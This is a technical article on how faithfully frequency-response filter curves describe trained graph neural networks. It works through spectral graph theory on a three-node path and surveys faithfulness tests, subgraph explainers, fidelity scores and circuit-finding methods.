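# How faithfully graph-filter descriptions explain what trained graph neural networks compute

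## Graph signals, graph filters and graph neural networks

A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, or scientific papers and the citations among them. The network also receives data about each node, and it uses the graph and this data to predict, for example, the subject of each paper or a property of the whole molecule. These networks forecast the weather, and Geisler, Kosmala and colleagues, in *Spatio-Spectral Graph Neural Networks*, credit them with a key part in the discovery of millions of crystal structures.

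Many researchers borrow an idea from signal processing and describe a graph neural network as a filter that strengthens some "frequencies" of the data on the graph and weakens others. A single curve can describe such a filter, just as a curve showing the boost or cut at each pitch describes an audio equaliser. Whether a network still works this way after training is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires some definitions.

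### Graphs and signals

The adjacency matrix A of a graph has one row and one column for every node. It holds a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The degree of a node is the number of its edges, and D is the diagonal matrix of the degrees. Nearly everything that follows rests on a matrix built from these two, the normalized Laplacian:

L = I − D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix. The factors D^(-1/2) divide each edge's entry by the square roots of the degrees of its two endpoints, which keeps nodes with many neighbours from dominating the others. The graphs here are undirected and connected, meaning that a path joins any two nodes.

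A graph signal assigns one number to each node. *Graph Signal Processing* (Ortega, Frossard and colleagues, 2017) gives as examples the graduation year of each member of a social network and the number of taxi pickups at each of 13,679 Manhattan intersections during one hour of a January evening. Most datasets have many numbers per node, called node features. Each feature is a separate signal on the same graph, called a channel.

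For example, a path of three nodes has one edge between the left and middle nodes and one between the middle and right nodes. The degrees from left to right are 1, 2 and 1, so each edge has the entry 1/√2, or about 0.71, in D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2). The rows of L are therefore (1, −0.71, 0), (−0.71, 1, −0.71) and (0, −0.71, 1).

### Why an eigenvalue measures variation

For any graph signal x, the number xᵀLx is a sum with one term per edge:

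xᵀLx = Σ over edges (i, j) of (x_i/√d_i − x_j/√d_j)²

where d_i is the degree of node i. To check this, start from the identity matrix in L, which contributes x_i² for every node, and share x_i² out equally among the d_i edges at that node. Each edge then holds x_i²/d_i + x_j²/d_j, and the adjacency part of L supplies the cross term that completes the square. The sum is small when neighbouring nodes carry similar values, after division by the square root of the degree, and large when they carry different ones.

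Since L is symmetric, it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. An eigenvector u is a signal that L only rescales, so Lu = λu, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If u has length 1, then uᵀLu = λuᵀu = λ. An eigenvalue of L is thus the amount by which its unit-length eigenvector varies across the edges of the graph. The sums for the path are as follows.

| Eigenvalue λ | Eigenvector | Values divided by √degree | Squared differences over the two edges |
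|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, √2, 1)/2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1)/√2 | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| 2 | (1, −√2, 1)/2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1 + 1 = 2 |

This is why the eigenvalues of L are called graph frequencies. An eigenvector with a low frequency changes little from neighbour to neighbour, and one with a high frequency changes a lot, usually by flipping sign across many edges. Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012), in *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*, compare this with ordinary Fourier analysis, where the waves are also eigenfunctions of a Laplace operator and the faster-oscillating ones have larger eigenvalues. They also explain the ordering in terms of variation. The first eigenvector has the least variation of any signal of length 1, and each later one has the least variation among signals of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier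 eigenvectors.

The frequencies of the normalized Laplacian always lie between 0 and 2, but a graph reaches 2 only if its nodes split into two groups with every edge running between the groups. The three-node path splits this way, with its end nodes in one group and its middle node in the other. The eigenvector at frequency 0 is proportional to the square root of the degree rather than constant, so the path's middle node gets √2 times the value of its neighbours. The analogy with sound has limits. Ortega and colleagues warn, for example, that graph frequencies can be very unevenly spaced.

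### The graph Fourier transform and graph filters

The graph Fourier transform rewrites a graph signal as a weighted sum of the eigenvectors of L. The weight of each eigenvector is its dot product with the signal. For example, the signal (1, 0, 0), which is 1 on the left node and 0 elsewhere, has weights 1/2, 1/√2 and 1/2. All three weights are nonzero, so this signal contains every frequency of the graph. Adding up the eigenvectors with these weights gives (1, 0, 0) back.

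A graph filter multiplies each of these components by its own factor, or gain, and does not mix them. The function g(λ) that gives the gain at each frequency is the frequency response, and its plot is the filter curve. In matrix form, with the eigenvectors as the columns of U and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, a filter turns a signal x into

y = U g(Λ) Uᵀ x

Reading from the right, Uᵀ transforms the signal, g(Λ) applies the gains, and U puts the components back together.

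The response g(λ) = 2 − λ has gains 2, 1 and 0 at the path's frequencies 0, 1 and 2. It changes the components of the signal (1, 0, 0) from 1/2, 1/√2 and 1/2 to 1, 1/√2 and 0, and the reassembled signal is (1, 0.71, 0). The filter has spread some of the left node's value to the middle node and removed the highest frequency. The signal is now smoother, and its variation xᵀLx, relative to its squared length, has fallen from 1 to 1/3. A filter like this, which keeps mainly the low frequencies, is low-pass. The response g(λ) = λ has gains 0, 1 and 2 and is high-pass. It turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, −0.71, 0), which sharpens the contrast between the left node and its neighbour. The response g(λ) = λ(2 − λ) has gains 0, 1 and 0 and is band-pass. It keeps only the middle frequency and turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0, −0.5).

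All of these examples can be computed without the eigenvectors. The filter 2 − λ is the matrix 2I − L, which equals I + D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), and multiplying (1, 0, 0) by that matrix gives (1, 0.71, 0). Each node keeps its own value and adds a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. The same method works for every polynomial filter, one whose response is a polynomial in λ, because L^k has the same eigenvectors as L, with each eigenvalue λ replaced by λ^k.

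The degree of the polynomial limits how far the filter reaches on the graph. Shuman and colleagues point out that the entry of L^k for two nodes is zero whenever the shortest path between them has more than k edges, so a filter of degree K combines information from at most K hops away. In the example above, the degree-1 filter 2 − λ produced 0 at the right node, while the degree-2 filter λ(2 − λ) produced −0.5 there. Applying 2 − λ twice also reaches that node and gives (1.5, 1.41, 0.5).

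### What a layer of a graph neural network does

Most graph neural networks work by message passing: layer by layer, they update each node's features from those of its neighbours. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the general scheme with two learned functions, one that condenses the features of a node's neighbours and one that combines the result with the node's own features. In many common networks it reduces to a short formula:

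H′ = σ(M H W)

H is the table of node features, with one row per node and one column per channel. M is the aggregation operator, the matrix a layer uses to combine each node's features with its neighbours'. W is a matrix of learned weights that mixes the old channels to form each new one. The nonlinearity σ acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

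Suppose the signal on the path has two channels, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let M be the filter 2I − L. Aggregation multiplies each channel by M, giving (1, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 1). Let W subtract the second channel from the first, leaving a single channel, (1, 0, −1). ReLU then changes the −1 to 0, so the layer returns (1, 0, 0). Multiplication by M was the only step that moved values along edges, and the only graph filter in the layer.

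### From spectral networks to learnable polynomials

The earliest graph neural networks, from the 2000s, were a form of recurrent neural network. A second line of work, which grew out of signal processing, introduced filters. In *Spectral Networks and Deep Locally Connected Networks on Graphs*, Bruna, Szlam and colleagues (2013) applied the definition of a filter directly. Each layer of their network transforms the channels with the eigenvectors of a Laplacian, multiplies every component by a freely learned number, transforms back and applies a nonlinearity. This requires one parameter per eigenvector for each pair of input and output channels, plus two multiplications by a large eigenvector matrix in every pass. To reduce the number of parameters, they proposed learning the multipliers at a few frequencies and filling in the rest with a smooth curve.

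*Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering* (Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst, 2016) introduced ChebNet, which avoids computing eigenvectors by making each filter a polynomial in the Laplacian. The polynomial is written as a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials T_k, where T_0(x) = 1, T_1(x) = x and T_k(x) = 2x T_(k−1)(x) − T_(k−2)(x). Each further term therefore takes one more multiplication by the Laplacian, whose entries are mostly zero. The frequencies must first be rescaled to run from −1 to 1. On the path, this replaces λ with λ − 1, so the filter 2 − λ has coefficients 1 and −1. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ChebNet treated each image as a signal on a graph of pixels and classified 99.14% of the images correctly, against 99.33% for an ordinary image network of the same layout. ChebNet learns a separate filter for every pair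 of input and output channels, so the second layer of the digit classifier, which has 32 input channels and 64 output channels, learns 2,048 filters.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, simplified ChebNet much further to obtain the graph convolutional network (GCN). They cut ChebNet's polynomial to degree 1, took the largest frequency to be about 2, and tied the two remaining coefficients together. This gives θ(I + D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2)), which is the filter 2 − λ times a single number θ. Because this matrix can double some components, values can explode or vanish in a deep stack of such layers. Kipf and Welling therefore added an edge from every node to itself and recomputed the degrees, which they called the renormalization trick. This changes the filter's gains somewhat. Replacing θ with a weight matrix W then gives the layer σ(MHW).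 The graph completely determines the aggregation operator M, and training adjusts only W, so a GCN layer's filter is fixed before training.

Kipf and Welling tested the model on citation networks, including Cora. Cora has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges, and each paper has 1,433 features that record its words. They trained the model to sort the papers into seven classes, using the labels of 20 papers per class. Researchers have used Cora to test graph neural networks ever since.

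Graph attention networks replace the fixed aggregation operator with one that depends on the node features. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) proposed them in *Graph Attention Networks* as an alternative to spectral methods, in which the learned filters depend on the eigenvectors of one particular graph. For every edge, an attention layer computes a score from the features of the two nodes, then rescales the scores around each node so that they are positive and sum to 1. Each node's new features are the average of its own and its neighbours' transformed features, weighted by these scores. The layer still aggregates with a matrix M, but the same trained layer will generally use a different M for different features on the same graph.

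Later designs returned to polynomials and let training choose the coefficients. *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network* (Chien, Peng and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPR-GNN, in which a small neural network first processes each node's features separately. A single polynomial filter with learned coefficients, positive or negative, then combines the results across the graph. *BernNet* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2021) writes the polynomial as a sum of bumps spaced evenly between frequency 0 and frequency 2, each with a learned, non-negative height. The heights give a rough picture of the filter curve without further calculation. He, Huang and colleagues complained that earlier networks with learned filters could not show intuitively what they had learned.

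### The claim in its weak and its strong form

He and colleagues open their paper by saying that "many popular GNNs operate as polynomial graph spectral filters". Such a statement can be read in two quite different ways.

The weak form of the claim is that a layer's aggregation is a graph filter, meaning that the aggregation operator M equals g(L) for some function g. For example, I + D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2) equals 2I − L. Because this claim concerns a single matrix, algebra can settle it. Geisler and colleagues write that in practice many message-passing networks apply a polynomial of degree 1 in L at each layer, with nonlinearities and transformations of each node's features between these steps.

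The strong form holds that the trained network, with its weights, nonlinearities and all its layers, behaves as the filter does, so the curve can be used to predict what the network will do. If the curve is low-pass, for example, the network should hardly react to a change in only the high-frequency part of its input. Inspecting M alone cannot establish this, because M is only one part of the computation.

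The step from weak to strong is easy to take without noticing, and having several channels makes it harder to justify. Vasileiou and colleagues define the frequency response of a layer with several channels as a matrix at each frequency, with an entry for every pair of input and output channels. For a GCN layer before its nonlinearity, that matrix is the gain g(λ) times the same weights at every frequency, so one curve does describe how the layer treats frequencies. For ChebNet, the matrix contains all 2,048 curves, so any single curve drawn for such a layer depends on how someone chose to summarize them. GPR-GNN has a single curve, but it describes how the filter acts on the output of the first network, which has already transformed each node's raw features nonlinearly.

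People want the strong form to be true because a filter curve fits in a small plot, whereas a network has too many weights for anyone to read. A GCN for Cora with 32 hidden channels has 45,856 in its first weight matrix alone. Chien and colleagues say their model, GPR-GNN, is easy to interpret because examining its learned coefficients helps determine the optimal polynomial filter for a graph. *Spectro-Riemannian Graph Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same case for GPR-GNN in nearly the same words, so the idea is still in use.

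Researchers also use the filter description to explain why networks fail and to design new ones. Linked nodes tend to share a label in homophilic graphs and to have different labels in heterophilic ones. Chien and colleagues argue from the filter curve that networks with fixed low-pass filters are inadequate for heterophilic graphs, where the useful signal changes from neighbour to neighbour. Vasileiou and colleagues use the frequency response to explain oversmoothing, the convergence of node representations as layers are added: a gain below 1, applied once per layer, shrinks a frequency component geometrically. They also recommend the response as a design tool, since an engineer can choose which band of frequencies a filter lets through.

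Arguments of this kind treat the curve as a guide to the behaviour of whole trained models, so they depend on the strong form of the claim being true. Vasileiou and colleagues, who favour the spectral view for such questions, also mention Guo and others (2025), who argue that spectral networks may rely on spectral information far less than most people believe.

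## What makes a filter description faithful, and how to check it

A filter description explains a trained network, or one of its layers, by a frequency-response curve. The description is faithful if predictions drawn from the curve match what the network does, as the strong form of the claim requires. Checking this means working out what the network should do if the curve is right, then running the network to see whether it does. Good accuracy or a curve that looks sensible for the dataset is not enough to show that the description is faithful.

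Five tests check whether a filter description is faithful: response, commutation, substitution, intervention and transfer. For each test, the description must state where in the network the signal enters, where it leaves, and which channels the curve covers. A curve for GPR-GNN, for instance, covers only the polynomial at the end, so a test that starts from the raw features would include parts of the network that the curve doesn't describe.

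### Response

A graph filter does not mix frequency components, so it cannot create ones that its input lacks. *Graph Neural Networks Are More Than Filters* (2024) relies on this fact. The response test feeds eigenvectors into the trained network one at a time and compares the measured gains with the filter's curve. It also checks for frequency creation, which occurs when the output contains components absent from the input.

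On the three-node path from earlier, the eigenvector at frequency 1 is (0.71, 0, −0.71). Suppose a layer aggregates with the filter 2 − λ and then applies ReLU. The filter has a gain of 1 at this frequency, so aggregation leaves the eigenvector unchanged, but ReLU then turns the −0.71 into 0. The output (0.71, 0, 0) has components 0.35, 0.5 and 0.35 at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. Half of its energy (the sum of the squared components) is now at frequencies absent from the input, and the measured gain at frequency 1 is half the gain given by the filter curve.

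*How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the general formula. Applying σ to the node values is the same as applying Uᵀσ(U·) to the frequency components. U mixes all the components into node values, σ changes each value, and Uᵀ spreads the result back over the frequencies.

The same layer passes the test at frequency 0. That eigenvector is positive everywhere, so ReLU leaves the output unchanged and the gain is 2, as predicted. If the eigenvector's sign is flipped, the output is zero. A linear map is determined by its responses to the eigenvectors, but a nonlinear network can respond to a sum of eigenvectors quite differently from how it responds to each alone. Real node features are such sums, so a failed response test is more informative than a passed one.

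### Commutation

When all the eigenvalues of L are distinct, a linear map H is a polynomial filter if and only if it commutes with L, meaning HL = LH. Testing this equality is a quicker check that needs no eigenvectors.

Sandryhaila and Moura (2012) proved the result for the adjacency matrix A in *Discrete Signal Processing on Graphs*. They treat multiplication by A, which they call the graph shift, as the graph version of delaying a sound by one sample. A map is shift-invariant if it commutes with the graph shift. Their theorem requires the characteristic and minimal polynomials of A to be equal. For a symmetric matrix such as L, this means that no eigenvalue repeats.

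To prove this for L, suppose HL = LH and Lu = λu. Then L(Hu) = H(Lu) = λHu, so Hu is either zero or another eigenvector at frequency λ. If the only eigenvectors at that frequency are multiples of u, then Hu = gu for some number g, which is the gain. With n distinct frequencies there are n gains, and some polynomial of degree at most n − 1 matches the gain at every frequency. Conversely, every polynomial in L commutes with L. Teke and Vaidyanathan (2016) list "polynomial", "shift-invariant" and "alias-free" as equivalent in classical signal processing. The last of these is roughly what the response test checks, that no frequency comes out as another.

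When L has repeated eigenvalues, an operation can commute with L without being a polynomial in L. A triangle, for example, has the eigenvalue 0 once and 1.5 twice. Moving every value one node clockwise commutes with L, because the triangle looks the same from each of its nodes. But no polynomial in L can do this, since a polynomial gives a node's two neighbours equal weight. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Shift-enabled graphs*, proved that Sandryhaila and Moura's condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and objected that it is often ignored. This matters for molecules, because a ring of six identical atoms has two repeated eigenvalues, so an operation that commutes with its L may not be a polynomial in L.

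A trained network is rarely linear, but it behaves almost linearly near any input. Its Jacobian J at that input is the matrix of rates at which each node's output changes with each node's input. The matrix UᵀJU holds the same rates for frequency components. For a graph filter, this matrix is diagonal and its diagonal entries are the filter's gains. A nonzero entry off the diagonal means that changing the input's component at one frequency changes the output's component at another. The sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, divided by the sum of all the squared entries, measures how far the network is from a filter at that input.

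On the path, aggregation with 2 − λ turns the input (2, 0, −1) into (2, 0.71, −1), and ReLU sets the last value to zero. UᵀJU is then as follows.

| | Input frequency 0 | Input frequency 1 | Input frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output frequency 0 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Output frequency 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output frequency 2 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |

The squared entries add up to 3.5, of which 1.0 (29%) is off the diagonal. The diagonal gains are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, while the filter curve gives 2, 1 and 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), every aggregated value is positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the off-diagonal share is zero. The measurement therefore has to cover many realistic inputs. The diagonal should also be compared across inputs, because a network whose gains depend on the input is not a fixed filter, even if it never mixes frequencies. When eigenvalues repeat, the entries that link eigenvectors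 of the same frequency depend on an arbitrary choice of eigenvectors, so they have to be treated as one block.

This is laborious when there are several channels. Cora has 1,433 features and seven classes, so there are 10,031 such matrices, one for each pair of input and output channels, though a sample of them would be enough.

This test is elementary algebra, not an established benchmark, but two recent papers use parts of it. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) defines the Jacobian in the graph Fourier domain, but for a different purpose, to bound its size. *Full-Spectrum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer, computing an optimal convolution matrix for each graph and measuring how much of its energy lies near the diagonal in the eigenbasis of L. That share is larger for the homophilic citation graphs Cora and Citeseer than for heterophilic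 graphs. These measurements describe the operator that would suit the data, which may differ from what a trained network has learned. The same paper notes that an attention layer's matrix generally does not commute with L, so attention layers usually fail the commutation test even before any nonlinearity is applied.

### Substitution, intervention and transfer

The remaining tests use predictions. In a substitution test, the experimenter replaces the network, or the layers that the curve describes, with the filter and compares the two sets of predictions node by node. Comparing accuracies is not enough, because two classifiers that are each right on 80% of the nodes can disagree on as many as 40% of them. If the experimenter retrains the other weights around the filter, a good result shows only that the filter suffices for the task, not that the original network worked that way.

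An intervention test changes the filter's curve and checks whether the network's output matches what the new curve predicts. This is easy in GPR-GNN, where the experimenter can overwrite the polynomial's coefficients, but in a GCN the experimenter has to alter the aggregation operator. Suppose a network on the path gives the two end nodes different classes, and someone sets the gain at frequency 1 to zero. The eigenvectors at frequencies 0 and 2 have equal values on the two ends, so the filter's output must now be equal there for any input. If everything after the filter processes each node separately, the network must give both ends the same class. If it still gives them different classes, information is getting through by a route that the curve leaves out, such as a connection that carries the original features around the filter.

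Intervention can find such a bypass where substitution misses it, because the filter and the bypass may carry the same information on ordinary data. Its weakness is that deleting a frequency band can give later layers values unlike any they received in training. A fair experiment would therefore include edits of similar size that should be harmless according to the curve.

To test transfer, one uses the curve to predict the network's behaviour on a different graph. A path of four nodes has frequencies 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, so the response 2 − λ predicts gains of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Measurements on the three-node path alone could not have established these gains, because the response 2 − λ + λ(λ − 1)(λ − 2) matches 2 − λ at that path's frequencies, 0, 1 and 2, but gives 1.875 at frequency 0.5 and 0.125 at frequency 1.5 on the longer path. Measurements on one graph fix the curve only at that graph's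 frequencies, and the values between them are guesses until they are tested on another graph.

### Subgraph explanations and fidelity scores

Most work on explaining graph neural networks looks for the part of the input that mattered most to one prediction, and does not use filters. *GNNExplainer* (2019) is the best-known method. According to *Explanation from Specification* (2020), it finds a subgraph of limited size, with a subset of the node features, that has high mutual information with the network's output. High mutual information means that knowing the subgraph leaves little uncertainty about the prediction. GNNExplainer has to start afresh for every prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo and others introduced in 2020, explains predictions collectively and carries over to new graphs, according to the survey *Graph-level Neural Networks* (2022).

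Researchers usually score subgraph explanations by fidelity, which comes in two forms. The first measures how much the predicted probability changes when the network is given only the explanatory subgraph, so a small change is good. The second measures the change when that subgraph is removed, so a large change is good. For example, if a network gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and 0.85 when given only one ring of its atoms, the change is 0.05 and the ring looks like a good explanation by the first measure.

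Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, object that the cut-down graphs are unlike anything in the training data, so a prediction may change because important edges are gone or simply because the graph is unfamiliar. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, they found that the network's internal representations of fragments from a toxic molecule lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The network classified these fragments as non-toxic even though they were valid toxic ones. They also scored reference explainers of known quality. On a dataset of digit images, an explainer that ranked the edges in exactly the wrong order got the best fidelity score.

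GInX-Eval removes the top-ranked edges in stages (10%, 20% and so on) from both the training and test graphs, fine-tunes the network at each stage, and measures the accuracy it can still reach. On synthetic graphs that contain either a house shape or a grid, accuracy fell sharply after 10% of the edges were removed when the truly relevant edges went first, while removing the irrelevant ones first did not reduce it. Without fine-tuning, both orders reduced accuracy. By this measure, PGExplainer and several gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking of edges, while GNNExplainer was competitive with the true ranking.

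But the random ranking was also competitive with the true one on every dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues attribute this partly to strong correlations among the informative edges. Fine-tuning also produces a different network, which may learn to use edges that the original ignored. GInX-Eval therefore measures what information the edges hold for a network that can adapt, rather than what the original network did with them. The underlying problem remains open, and *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) still warns that fidelity measures can shift the data distribution and favour explanations with redundant parts.

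Deleting an edge also changes L, along with its eigenvectors and frequencies. For example, cutting the right-hand edge of the three-node path leaves a two-node path, with frequencies 0 and 2, and an isolated node, so frequency 1 no longer exists. An edge-removal score therefore cannot serve as evidence about a filter curve on the original graph.

### Explanations that score well and explain nothing

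Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, put the fidelity scores into a common form. An explanation is sufficient if the output stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if the output changes whenever the explanation does. Existing scores estimate these properties by averaging over a chosen set of changes. Azzolin and colleagues prove that two choices of this set can give the same explanation scores as far apart as the scale allows. In their experiments, the choice also changed the ranking of three models, but the spreads overlapped enough that the proof is better evidence that the choice matters.

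Some common necessity scores also don't fall when an explanation includes irrelevant nodes. Suppose a one-layer network classifies the first node in a long line, so only that node and its neighbour can affect the result. If the test deletes the entire explanation, an explanation containing only those two nodes gets the same score as one containing the whole line, because both deletions cut the first node off from its neighbour.

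Their most surprising result is that, for a network with L layers that never maps two different neighbourhoods to the same output, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's class is everything within L hops of the node. This explanation is the same whatever weights the network has learned, so it can't be used to learn anything about the effect of training. The filter curve of a GCN has the same defect. It can be an entirely correct description of the aggregation step, but it is fixed before training, so it doesn't show what the network learned.

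One response is to build networks that first select a subgraph and then classify using only that subgraph. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) found limitations both in these models and in the measures of their faithfulness. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly such models can fail. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that are always present, and the task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The selecting part of the network can count the red and blue nodes itself, then output the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifying part predicts the answer from that node's colour. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation is a node that has nothing to do with the task.

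Azzolin and colleagues proved that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy this way, then trained three designs to do it on purpose. The attacked models mostly kept their accuracy. The researchers then used these models' explanations, which were known to be false, to test the faithfulness scores. For each score, they counted how many false explanations it rejected, allowing 50 changes per graph. The results for one design, SMGNN, were as follows.

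| Dataset | Keep only the explanation | Remove the explanation | Swap in the rest of another graph | Delete random edges outside it | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Digit images | 88% | 58% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 59% | 5% | 99% | 72% | 96% |
| Sentences | 8% | 44% | 14% | 4% | 54% |

EST, their own score, starts from the explanation, adds back various parts of the original graph, and rejects the explanation if any of these intermediate graphs changes the prediction. EST was the most consistent score, but it still missed about half of the false explanations on two of the datasets. It can also reject a good explanation because an intermediate graph is unlike those the network was trained on, and it does not detect irrelevant parts of an explanation that includes everything relevant.

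False explanations also arose without an attack. An ordinarily trained SMGNN classified 86.8% of the digit images correctly while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another design, GSAT, highlighted the digits on the same data, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations.

The method in these experiments applies directly to filter curves, though none of the experiments involves them. Before trusting a substitution or intervention test, researchers should try it on a curve they know is wrong, such as one from a different network with similar accuracy. If the wrong curve passes as easily as the right one, passing is little evidence that a curve is faithful.

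### Circuits and attention graphs

A different approach is to look inside the network for a circuit, a small set of connections that carries out a computation. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) adapts circuit-finding methods from language models to graph neural networks. It runs the network on a normal input and a corrupted copy. It then scores each connection by multiplying the change in the signal entering it by the gradient of the loss at the receiving neuron, and averages over nodes and graphs. Finally, it assembles the high-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output.

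Their clearest case is a two-layer network trained to find shortest distances from a source node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeatedly updating each node's distance to the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the connecting edge. Out of 18,240 connections in the network, the method found a circuit of 10 that implements this rule. Alone, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the loss to about 21,871. The training graphs had at most 6 nodes and the test graphs up to 200, so the result held on much larger graphs. This single experiment comes close to combining substitution, intervention and transfer.

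This was a favourable case because the network had been trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and earlier theory had already predicted the 10-parameter solution. The method still led to an unexpected finding when He, Jenne and colleagues trained a network to report reachability as well as distance. The network computed reachability by multiplying its distance estimate by a negative number and adding a constant, instead of learning a separate search procedure. Test scores had not revealed this shortcut, since the network was perfectly accurate on reachability. A filter curve would not have shown it either, because taking a minimum over neighbours is not a linear operation and has no frequency response.

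El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, summarize how information moves between nodes in a graph transformer, which uses attention much as a graph attention network does but may let every node attend to every other. They average the parallel attention matrices within each layer, then multiply the averages across layers. If node i attends to j in the second layer and j attended to k in the first, the product includes the indirect flow from k to i.

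In experiments on seven datasets, including Cora, the flow in models with unrestricted attention did not tend to resemble the input graph. If a network makes little use of the edges it receives, the frequencies of those edges describe it poorly. On heterophilic graphs, different designs reached similar accuracy with different patterns of flow, so similar accuracy is no reason to expect similar mechanisms. The evidence is descriptive, however. An attention matrix records the weights a layer gives to other nodes but leaves out the learned transformations of the features. El and colleagues call the work preliminary.

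### What a curve can explain and a subgraph cannot

A subgraph explanation usually covers one prediction, though some methods describe a whole model. For example, *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023) defines a model-level explanation as a distinctive pattern that appears in many graphs of the same predicted class. That pattern is still a piece of graph, whereas a filter curve describes an operation applied to every node at once.

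At the left node of the three-node path, the low-pass filter 2 − λ returns the node's value plus 0.71 times its neighbour's, and the high-pass filter λ returns the node's value minus 0.71 times its neighbour's. Both filters use the same two nodes and the same edge, so a subgraph explanation can be the same for both even though their curves are opposites. A subgraph can show that a paper's citations influenced its predicted subject, but not whether the network averaged the paper with its neighbours or contrasted it with them.

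The filter curve doesn't show which nodes or connections produced a particular output. With the filter 2 − λ, the signal (1, 0, 0) gives the left node an output of 1, which comes entirely from its own value. The signal (0, 1, 0) gives it an output of 0.71, which comes entirely from its neighbour, but the curve is the same for both signals. A chemist who wants to know which atoms led the network to classify a molecule as toxic needs the subgraph, and so does anyone checking whether a particular connection influenced a loan decision.

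Some rules are hard to describe with a subgraph or a linear function alone. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) pairs a subgraph-selecting network with a simple linear classifier. One task combined a shape in the graph with a threshold on the node features, so the subgraph part could learn the shape and the linear part could learn the threshold. Faithfulness on this task improved by almost a factor of ten in most settings. The linear part brought no real gain on a task that involved only shapes.

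## Proofs: when a network is exactly a graph filter, and what stops it from being one

In a layer σ(MHW), the aggregation operator M, the weights W and the nonlinearity σ can each invalidate a filter description in a different way. Algebra can show which of them does so in a given design. The simplest case is a layer that is exactly a filter.

### Polynomial filters and message passing

A polynomial filter multiplies a signal by h₀I + h₁L + … + h_K L^K. Each power of L only rescales L's eigenvectors, so the filter never mixes frequencies. *Learning Stable Graph Neural Networks via Spectral Regularization* (Gao and Isufi, 2022) shows this.

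The same polynomial can also be computed by K steps of message passing without a nonlinearity. For example, two steps are enough to apply the band-pass filter 2λ − λ² to the signal (1, 0, 0) on the three-node path. In the first step, each node combines its own value with its neighbours', weighted by its row of L, which gives (1, −0.71, 0). Repeating this on the result gives (1.5, −1.41, 0.5). Each node keeps both values and subtracts the second from twice the first, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). This is exactly the filter's output, computed without eigenvectors and with each node receiving values only from its neighbours.

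Vasileiou and colleagues prove this for every matrix that message passing can apply by summing over neighbours. The normalized Laplacian is one such matrix, because a node can compute its degree by having each neighbour send it a 1, and can divide by the square root of that degree locally. If multiplying by the matrix once takes T rounds of messages, a polynomial filter of degree K takes KT rounds.

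They also prove a converse. A message-passing layer usually contains two small neural networks, one that computes the messages and one that updates each node. If both use ReLU, a stack of polynomial layers of degree at most 1 can reproduce the layer exactly. A polynomial layer of degree 0 ignores the graph and acts on each node separately, so a few of these can compute the messages. A degree-1 layer then sums the messages by multiplying by the adjacency matrix, and more degree-0 layers compute the update. Because ReLU erases negative values that the update may need later, the construction stores ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in separate channels and recovers x as their difference. When the two small networks have two layers each, the stack needs five layers, four of which have degree 0. If the message and update functions are only assumed to be continuous, a stack of this kind can approximate the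 message-passing layer as closely as desired, provided that node degrees and feature values are bounded.

The theorem shows that the two families can compute the same functions. Its "spectral network" is a stack of filters with nonlinearities between them. In the construction, information moves along edges only through a single multiplication by the adjacency matrix, and everything learned is in the networks that act on each node. The theorem gives no frequency response for the stack as a whole, so it does not support the strong form of the filter claim.

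The two families also tell the same graphs apart. The Weisfeiler–Leman test compares two graphs by giving every node the same label, or a label based on its features, and then repeatedly relabelling each node according to its current label and those of its neighbours. If the label counts ever differ, the graphs are different. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that both families can separate exactly the pairs that this test separates, as long as the spectral network's matrix is one that message passing could compute. Without that condition, the matrix itself could contain the information needed to tell the graphs apart.

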